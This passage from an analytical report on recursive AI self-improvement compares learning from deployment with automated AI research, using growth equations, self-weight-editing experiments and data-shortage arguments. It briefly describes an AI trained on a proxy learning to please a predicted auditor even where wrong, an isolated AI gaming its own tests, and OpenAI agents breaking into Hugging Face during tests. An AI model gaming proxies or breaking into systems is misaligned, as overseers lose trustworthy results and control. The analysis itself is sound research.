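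Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so these results cover only notes and context. Their longest series has 90 problems, far fewer than a bookkeeper would handle in a year, and companies have since released stronger models than the ones they tested.

How much experience helps also depends on how much one job resembles the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested agents with different memory designs on series of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Some series were built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while others were ordinary series without guaranteed overlap. The memory designs differed clearly only in the constructed series. In ordinary series and on held-out tasks, the gains were often limited, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which links 100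 subtasks in each of five domains, reports that working through tasks in order generally helps, but by amounts that vary greatly between models and domains. Experience should therefore help a bakery's bookkeeper, whose invoices recur every week, more than a consultant who gets a different kind of problem each month.

### A rapid change during 2026

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI models learn from practice using Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In July, its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no improvement by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher.

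This finding is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a later test that compares agents given eight practice games before two scored games with agents scored on their first two games. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting and other leading models complete two to three more. More recently, Ou identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs (*AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*).

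An outside audit in July had criticised the test for not getting the best out of the models, for instance by not making them reorganise their notes. Epoch AI changed the prompt and banned one overpowered card but left the note-taking up to the agents, so better notes probably account for much of the progress. The weights stay fixed throughout a run, so each agent's lessons are in its notes and context, and the ability to use them came with new models. This is an early sign that research is improving how well models learn on the job.

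Other tests point to quick learning within a single task. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gives agents 12 hours on each of 134 real-world tasks and fits their average score after t hours to the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there and β controls how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. The curve gives a score of about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. If it continued to hold, another twelve hours would add less than two points. A curve like this suggests that one agent at one task soon runs out of easy lessons. It can't show what would happen if thousands of agents pooled lessons from different tasks.

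ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to reach its solutions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra can therefore be very sample-efficient in a small, clean environment. Ordinary work allows fewer retries. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) separates training in a gym, where an agent can repeat a task and have it scored each time, from deployment, where it gets one live attempt and one piece of feedback. Earthborne Rangers is closer to the gym, while the bakery's bookkeeping is closer to deployment because the bookkeeper can't submit July's accounts repeatedly to have each attempt scored.

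### Models that edit their own weights

A model could also change its own weights without a training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights, its graded answers on practice maths problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked the usual training calculations. The model had to diagnose a fault, write a short program that altered some of its weights, and compare its answers before and after. In the main experiment, software then tested the edit on practice problems the model couldn't see, and the model decided whether to submit it.

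Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. It increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and afterwards fewer answers hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without ever answering. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from fixing the model's failure to stop, which is useful but differs from learning new mathematics. Smaller models did badly at the same task. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

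Each session also began from the original weights, so the eight sessions don't show whether improvements build on one another. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) tests this directly by having each edited model write the next edit. After five generations, accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about 0.3 points per generation. *Self-WSP* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with a model's self-edits raising its score on school maths problems from 11.8% to 61.0%. But another edited model reached 59.9% with only 32 numbers changed. So few numbers can't hold much arithmetic, so the model most likely had the ability already and something was stopping it from showing it.

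All three experiments used practice problems with known answers. They are closer to automated research than to learning on the job, since the model is doing an engineer's work on itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design that would combine the two. An agent works by day with fixed weights, and at night it may edit them using that day's experience. The only outside signal is whether it completed each task. The company would still have to merge the agents' separately edited weights.

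### What today's assistants keep

Early in 2026, Transformer reported that Claude's weights stayed frozen after release and that its memory of users was a separate database of chat information. The memory stores that Anthropic sells for agents also do not change the weights.

OpenAI's Dots are always-on personal agents. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes them as powered by Astra and built on existing model and agent capabilities. This suggests that a Dot is a released model with tools around it rather than a model that retrains itself after every task. The description doesn't establish whether OpenAI uses the sessions to train later models.

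Companies decide separately what an assistant remembers and which conversations to train on. A personal agent such as Meta's Muse could remember someone's diet for years without any change to the shared weights, and a company could train its next model on a conversation that the assistant can no longer access. Measuring what learning in deployment contributes therefore requires knowing which sessions the company may train on and when the resulting weights go into use, as well as what the assistant remembers. Cursor's Composer is the clearest example in this report of use changing shared weights within hours.

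### How much research AI already does

Chan and colleagues collect AI companies' reports about their own work. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google describes similarly wide use in coding and technical design.

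The share of code is the less informative of Anthropic's two figures, because writing code is only one step in producing a better model. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, cites Meta, where agents wrote 220% more code but the company shipped only 36% more features. Reviewing code, deciding what to build and waiting for experiments can all slow the work.

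The 26% comes closer to measuring research labour, though it still doesn't measure speed. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none. The same staff could then do at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as much work. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still supervise closely. It could be smaller if the automated tasks were the quick ones or if people spend much of the saved time checking results. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months would matter a great deal if it continued.

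Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably bringing them close to that point.

Anthropic has since given investors more recent figures in a prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan in the October 2026 filing, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. According to Linford, Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 puts Claude's share of new code at over 90% and warns that AI may be about to speed up research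 enough to cross a threshold in the company's own policy. At the prices customers pay, Anthropic's internal use of Claude in April would have cost more than its payroll.

The comparison with payroll uses list prices, which include a margin, so Anthropic's actual cost was presumably lower. Internal use also covers more than research. A company writing a prospectus has legal reasons to disclose risks fully and commercial reasons to describe its technology as powerful. Even so, the filing supports the view that AI labour inside Anthropic is now comparable in scale with human labour. Cursor's figures do not show live training having an effect of that size on a model's ability.

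### Indicators that would separate the loops

The simplest comparison, between an AI company's progress and the growth in its use, can't currently separate the two loops because use and research automation are rising together. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes press reports that put Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and roughly $17 billion for the third quarter alone. Customers were therefore using Claude far more during the same months that it took over more of Anthropic's research. Either change could have improved the models, and better models also attract more customers.

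Comparing fields of work is more promising. For each field, such as bookkeeping or programming, an analyst could estimate

gain = a + b × (customer use) + c × (research effort)

with use and research effort taken from the period before the gain. A large b would point towards the deployment loop. A large c would show that gains follow research effort, and the analyst would then have to ask how much of that effort AI systems supplied.

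Some of the data for this already exists. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks Epoch AI's general capability index down by field. Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) points to a new dataset on how people use ChatGPT and to figures on OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding. But companies direct research towards fields where customers pay, so b and c may be hard to tell apart. Some fields are also easier to train in. Models can practise maths without customers because a program can often check the answer, and this alone might explain Astra's lead there.

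This problem is smaller for skills that only one of the loops is likely to improve. Hardly any customer pays an agent to play Earthborne Rangers, so customers' sessions of the game can't explain much of the recent gains in it. Those gains are better evidence of general progress in training. The opposite case would be a skill that no research team has reason to work on, such as splitting flour invoices between a bakery and the café next door. If new checkpoints did this correctly for firms that had never explained it, pooled experience would be the likely cause.

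A company could get a cleaner measurement by training two versions of a model from the same checkpoint with the same amount of computing, one on recent customer sessions and the other on simulated tasks. It would then test both on work that neither had seen. The difference in their results would measure what field experience adds beyond extra training. Repeating the comparison every few months would show whether that contribution was growing, which a single A/B test against an older version can't show.

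The research loop needs a different test, because the share of code written by AI can rise while the pace of progress stays the same. The company could give some research teams its newest model and others last year's, and compare how long they take to reach the same improvement in training efficiency. If each generation of models shortened that time by more than the last, the loop would be getting stronger. The company would also have to record how much computing each team used for experiments, since a team with the better model might also have more chips.

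Copies that work as AI researchers make the two loops harder to measure separately, because what they learn on one project may help with the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a test of how an agent's earlier work changes its starting point, exploration and results as it moves through a series of machine-learning projects. On each project, the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. A company could run a similar test on its internal agents by clearing the memory of some of them between projects. If it also trains on their sessions, it would need a third group running on weights from before that training. The differences between the groups would show how much learning in deployment speeds up research, which a company would miss if it tracked only its customers' sessions.

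## Estimating how fast each loop could run

Either loop leads to a takeoff only if its gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding more. Economists have an equation for this that fits the research loop. For the deployment loop, the only starting point is Patel's guess about diminishing returns, but it is specific enough to turn into a comparable model.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful work the company gets from a given number of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model that economists use for innovation in general:

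dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If the number of researchers stays the same, a positive β makes the growth rate fall.

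Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = k A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ

If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes only 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. These times add up to a finite total, so in the equation A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects A to become infinite, but the equation could still describe the years before it breaks down.

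Published estimates usually define r as λ/β instead. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as the exponent and is almost equal to it when β is close to 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

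Chan and colleagues average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39 on either definition. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly the current rate for training efficiency. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and nine of them take about 17 months. By that point software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. The same calculation with other values of r shows how much depends on this one number:

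| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months |

The 17 months begin once AI does all the research, not today. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

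The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. One possible explanation is that computing power grew over the same years, so the fit attributes some of the progress from extra chips to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimate of r too high. They also give reasons it could be too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run.

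### What fixed computing power would do to the estimate

The equation assumes that AI researchers can make progress on a fixed stock of chips, although they also need those chips for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing and one third on people. In a standard model where spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, doubling only the researchers helps a third as much as doubling both inputs. This reduces their rough estimates of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

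A different formula allows a large acceleration but puts a ceiling on it. Let K be computing power for experiments and L research labour, and let research output be

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2, the labour term approaches zero as L grows without limit, so R approaches (½)^(−5) K, or 32K. If K and L both start at 1, output can never rise more than 32-fold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports a limit of about 30-fold for this value of ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This limit would rule out a singularity but still allow a tenfold speed-up, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

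Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour is a poor substitute for computing if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but it can be a good one if small experiments are informative enough. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that automated research might improve those predictions.

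Two newer estimates put the research loop close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each chip supports on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is still limited by the people who do the remaining tasks.

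Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, compared with returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks. In simulations that vary all the inputs, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out computing for experiments, and a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely than in the simulations.

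*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each point on Epoch AI's general capability index would have to raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. Its figures imply that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, so each point would have to raise productivity by about 15% for the seven together to triple research effort. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would slightly less than double research effort. The loop is therefore not yet self-sustaining on these numbers, but the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. In a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the same researchers add that they cannot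 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Generation time

In the growth equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real improvements come in steps, because each one requires finding an idea, testing it, building it into a model and deploying that model. Ord shows that the time each step takes, called the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

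Suppose every trip round the loop takes three months and adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after the first trip, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three, and more than three million after 15 months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date because only finitely many trips have finished by then, and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, A reaches infinity after three months.

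To reach a vertical asymptote, the loop has to complete infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the trips take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, they take 4 years in total. But if the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If the generation time does shrink fast enough, the gains per trip can even get smaller, as long as they still add up to an unlimited total.

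Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is more likely than growth with one. Even the continuous equation allows this if progress depends on A in a slightly different way. With dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential and never reaches infinity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Its model may correctly predict a period of acceleration even if a minimum generation time prevents the singularity.

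The 17-month calculation has the same problem. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and the last four together take little more than three months, while a single large training run can take three months or longer. Keeping to that schedule would require either a sixteenfold improvement from one run or getting most of the gains from changes that need no long run. Chan and colleagues suggest improving one model repeatedly after its main training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient and could keep shortening them. Ord expects a limit to how short the loops can get, because those that take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

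*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how a fixed delay limits a loop that is already accelerating. The limit depends on a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which measures how much further gain one improvement leads to after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If this number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in a year, no matter how many researchers the company adds. With a three-month cycle, the limit is a factor of about five. Once research effort is very large, shortening the cycle therefore speeds up the loop more than adding researchers does.

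The research loop could still be fast. Ord expects growth to accelerate while the generation time falls, become a much faster exponential once that time stops falling, and level off as the software approaches some limit. Even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, companies would make a decade of progress each year.

### What a million copies would learn

For the deployment loop, Patel suggested in December 2025 that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He guessed that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. In symbols,

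error = c N^(−a)

where N is the number of copies that pool their experience, c is the error rate with a single copy and a describes how quickly extra copies help. Patel gives no value for a, so the ones below are only illustrations:

| a | Error removed by 10 times more copies | Error removed by 1,000 times more copies | Increase in copies needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 29% | about a million times |
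| 0.1 | 21% | 50% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 87% | about 10 times |
| 0.5 | 68% | 97% | 4 times |

A million copies working eight hours a day would gain 8 million hours of experience daily. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so that is 4,000 work-years a day, or a hundred 40-year careers. This may sound like enough experience to make up for such small exponents.

But most of this experience is repetition. Suppose all million copies work as bookkeepers. A problem that a human bookkeeper encounters once in a career comes up about 100 times on the first day, and one that occurs once in 1,000 work-years comes up about four times. By the end of that day, the copies together have encountered nearly everything in an ordinary career, and the second day adds little except more examples and a few very rare cases. A problem that occurs once in a million work-years takes about 250 days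 to appear.

Repeated examples do help when outcomes depend on luck, because averaging removes some of the noise. They help less if the copies make the same mistakes, which is likely when they all run on the same weights. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)q)

where q is the correlation between any two copies' errors. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million copies tell the company as much about a shared question as 100 independent ones would. Adding another million would barely change that.

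The value of a depends on how much of the job consists of rare problems. Suppose the kth most common kind of problem occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−b), and the model fails only at kinds that have never come up in the pool. For large pools, the error then falls as a power law with a = 1 − 1/b. If b is 2, a few kinds of problem dominate and a is 0.5. If b is 1.11, rare problems make up much of the work and a is only 0.1. In a job like that, the millionth copy still encounters new kinds of problem, but learning to solve each one removes a tiny share of the remaining errors.

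An AI gains much more from experience when it comes from different jobs. A million copies spread evenly over 1,000 occupations gather four work-years a day in each, which adds up to a 40-year career in each occupation after ten days. All the occupations are then on the steep early part of the curve. This supports Patel's picture of one AI learning every job at once more than it supports the idea that an AI keeps getting better at a single job because more copies do it.

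For the loop to accelerate, the better model also has to attract more work. Let D be the total experience gathered so far, with error falling as D^(−a), and suppose the number of copies at work rises as (1/error)^m. Experience then accumulates at a rate of

dD/dt = k D^(am)

This has the same form as the equation for the research loop, with a × m in place of r. If a is 0.1, m has to be above 10 for growth to be faster than exponential, which means halving the error has to bring in more than 1,000 times as much work. A pool of a million copies would reach a billion after one such increase. Use might jump when a model becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, but it can't keep jumping, because the number of jobs is limited. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop, from capability through economic output to data and back, and reach an equivalent condition. They expect such economic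 loops to be slower than the research loop.

Because the exponents are illustrative, this calculation can't show that the deployment loop is weak, but it does show what a company would have to measure. Research could also change the curve. When a is 0.1, a better learning method that halves c improves the model as much as running a thousand times more copies.

### How long each loop has to wait

Ord discusses only automated research. Applying his idea to learning in deployment is an inference, not a published result, but it affects estimates of how fast that loop could run.

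A merge may take hours, and Cursor's whole cycle takes about five, because programmers respond to its edits quickly. Feedback on many other tasks takes longer. The bakery's owner might review the bookkeeper's entries at the end of the week. An auditor might find a mistake in the accounts a year later, and a bank that lends to the bakery based on those accounts might wait three years to learn whether the loan is repaid. A million copies can make a million such loans in a day, but the data on which borrowers default will still take years to arrive.

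The company could still merge every day. After the first year it would get new audit results each day, but they would be for work done a year earlier by an older model. If the newest model had a new fault that only an audit could reveal, the company would not learn of it for another year. The loop's generation time runs from when a model does the work to when a successor trained on the outcome starts its own work, so it would be at least a year even with daily merges.

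The company could cut the wait from a year to a few minutes by training the bookkeeper on an early sign of the outcome, such as a second model's prediction of what the auditor will say. The bookkeeper would then learn to do what the second model predicts the auditor will approve, even where the prediction is wrong, so the company would still need real audits to find those mistakes.

Both loops therefore have fast and slow parts. Fine-tuning and better instructions can improve a research model in hours or days, while a large training run takes months. Research progress can shorten that training run, since a more efficient method reaches the same ability with less computing. But better software can't shorten the wait to see whether a three-year loan is repaid in full. In work with quick, reliable feedback, such as programming, the deployment loop might run about as fast as the research loop.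 In lending, medicine or management, it would probably fall behind once the easy lessons had run out.

### Whether the leader would pull away

The two equations have different implications for whether a company that gets ahead in one of these loops would stay ahead. When r is above 1, a company that stays a constant time ahead of another on the same research curve has a growing lead in ability. For example, if r = 1.39 and one company is two months behind, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good at the start and about six times as good when the leader reaches the tenfold speed-up.

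In the power-law model, a head start matters less over time. Patel's example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* is the four-month delay in releasing Mythos. If a rival with an equally good learning method and the same number of copies starts four months earlier, after a year it has 12 months of experience, compared with 8 for the delayed developer. With a = 0.1, the rival's error is 4% lower at that point and about 1% lower after three years. With a = 0.3, it is 11% lower after a year.

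A larger share of the work gives a company a lasting advantage. With a = 0.1, a company that has ten times as many copies as its rival keeps a 21% lower error rate for as long as the ratio holds. So the strongest reason to release early may be to win customers before rivals do, provided that those customers stay.

Patel (2026) expects them to stay, and compares AI companies with cloud providers, which sell similar services at high margins because switching between them is slow and expensive. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If switching meant retraining a replacement, the supplier could charge more. AI companies might also refuse their best models to any firm that won't let them train on its sessions. Large firms would try to resist, but they would risk losing an assistant that improves with use.

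Lock-in is easier to predict than a runaway lead, and it can make one less likely, because a company in second place would also have locked-in customers whose sessions would keep improving its model. The strength of lock-in also depends on where the lessons are stored. A firm could take a file of notes about its invoices to another supplier, but it probably couldn't take a fork of the supplier's weights.

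In December 2025, Patel argued against a runaway leader on the grounds that rivals copy quickly and earlier flywheels did little to reduce competition. Patel also assumed that continual learning will arrive in stages, as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt did, so rivals could copy each partial version as it appeared. But if a complete solution appeared suddenly, with no partial versions before it, Patel thought it could give its developer a decisive lead.

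The record up to early 2026 fits this better than it fits a runaway lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from a ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such scores, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. The ranking is good evidence about the earlier flywheels but weak evidence about the one Patel now expects. Votes on single answers don't measure how well a model does a job after months of practice, and no company had yet pooled such practice across many professions.

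In Burtsev's model, companies that copy each other's improvements can keep growth accelerating even if none could do so alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, so its gains would die out in isolation, and gets another 0.4 from the other company's work. The combined number is 1.1, so gains compound across the pair. Quick copying could therefore keep any one company from pulling far ahead while the whole industry speeds up.

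## Deciding whether fast progress needs experience in the field

The growth equation for the research loop describes the quality of AI software with a single number. A company could raise that number a lot by making its models better at AI research while they stayed mediocre at running a factory. A fast research loop would therefore transform the wider economy only if its gains carried over to other work, or if the AI it produced could learn that work quickly once deployed.

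### Reed's case for practice

Reed accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and doesn't rule out superintelligence. But Reed disputes that automated researchers inside a data centre would then soon produce an AI that can cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

Reed's May 2026 argument starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise, so a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Much recent progress comes from training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. An engineer may spend a week building one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Companies would be unlikely to pay for this if skill at one kind of work transferred easily to others.

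Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* predicts that training on thousands of varied environments will soon produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, as GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Mechanize builds these environments, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. Reed, whose example of the week-long repair comes from the company's own account of its work, had seen no compelling evidence for the forecast after more than a year of heavy reinforcement learning. If it came true, though, the case for practising each job separately would be much weaker.

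Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data for this practice. Programmers' work is itself text, so a model trained on public code learns directly from that work. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, and Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting models to code as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most occupations are still in that position.

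Reed argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data can't learn without any. This is the weakest step in the argument. For a lot of office work, the data exists but AI companies don't have it. The bakery's accounting software, for example, probably holds years of entries, corrections and changes that the auditor asked for. An AI company could buy such records in weeks, whereas nobody has records of how soldiers fared with a drone that hasn't been built. Even where the data is missing, a very efficient learner could catch up soon after it began work. Reed's point shows that a model couldn't master such a job before deployment, but not how long it would need afterwards.

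The last premise is that simulation can't replace experience in the field, and Reed gives two reasons. First, a closed lab would struggle to tell real improvement from better test scores. On SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some data exists only once people respond to something. Nobody knows which of two new products customers will prefer until the customers see them, so a simulated customer can only reflect its designer's guess. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Weeks of planning alone have never prepared Reed for what the other players do, and the plan is usually useless within minutes.

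Simulating software is much easier than simulating people. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a practice copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 500 sites would cost $10 million, which is little for OpenAI. The AI bookkeeper could learn every menu of an accounting program from such a copy. Simulating the bakery owner's reaction to a question about the flour is harder, and Cursor trains on live sessions for much the same reason.

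If all the premises hold, an isolated AI would improve against its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed concludes that policymakers' growing focus on internal use and automated research may be misplaced. Progress would depend on deployment and on whoever holds data about real work, which might give European industry more bargaining power than it realises. AI companies might take over industries one at a time to get the data.

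The premises don't fully support this conclusion about policy. A system can be dangerous without being good at everything, and models can practise hacking, mathematics and AI research entirely on computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during isolated tests. Reed also notes that coding is an exception, because a company like Anthropic is its own customer for it. Even if Reed is right about running a Fortune 500 company, regulators would still have good reason to watch what AI companies do internally.

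### How data shortages would affect the research loop

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, is the most detailed reply to this kind of argument. It divides the future into three phases, in which AI first comes to match people at AI research, then improves very rapidly inside a data centre, and finally learns the rest of the economy's jobs. In each phase, a company might have too few examples of some skill, only poor ones, or none at all.

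During the rapid phase, AI needs experience in AI research itself, and the company already has complete access to that field. If a model chooses experiments badly, engineers can study its choices and build training tasks to improve them. This answers Reed's argument as it applies to the research loop, but the dispute about what happens outside the data centre remains.

Automating AI research might take longer than enthusiasts expect. AI companies have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers choose which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most of the research process. Forethought accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

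Forethought expects two further slowdowns once the rapid phase begins, one of which is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum posts and codebases. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and models will learn far less from a few AI-written papers. An AI that matched human researchers on the old methods could fall behind them on its own inventions until it had written enough new training material or could learn from fewer examples.

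The other slowdown comes from the quality of the data. Companies now improve their training data partly by paying experts to produce it. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models for training. Once AI is better than the best bankers, they have nothing left to teach it, and it has to construct better examples than any it has seen.

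This matters for the estimates of r in the growth equation, because they come from past improvements in software. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive effect, and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as part of software progress, and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Extending the past trend therefore assumes that AI can replace what human experts have been supplying.

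Forethought thinks these shortages would slow the research loop without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that without the shortages, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortages make every step 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of the rapid phase.

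That reasoning depends on the handicap staying the same from one step to the next. It might grow instead, for example because checking a more capable system's work takes more effort. In Forethought's example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But in the earlier calculation with an r of 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by about a third with each doubling would stop doublings from getting shorter. Nobody has measured how the handicap changes above human level, so Forethought's conclusion is more likely to hold if progress would otherwise accelerate very steeply.

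A reader who commented on Forethought's essay argued that the loop may not accelerate at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good judgement about research has to keep up with a changing field, where each new method comes with few examples. Forethought answered a similar objection by saying that people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, while AI did the rest. That could sustain the loop in its early stages, but people would then limit its pace for as long as AI needed their judgement.

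### Taking a learning algorithm out of the data centre

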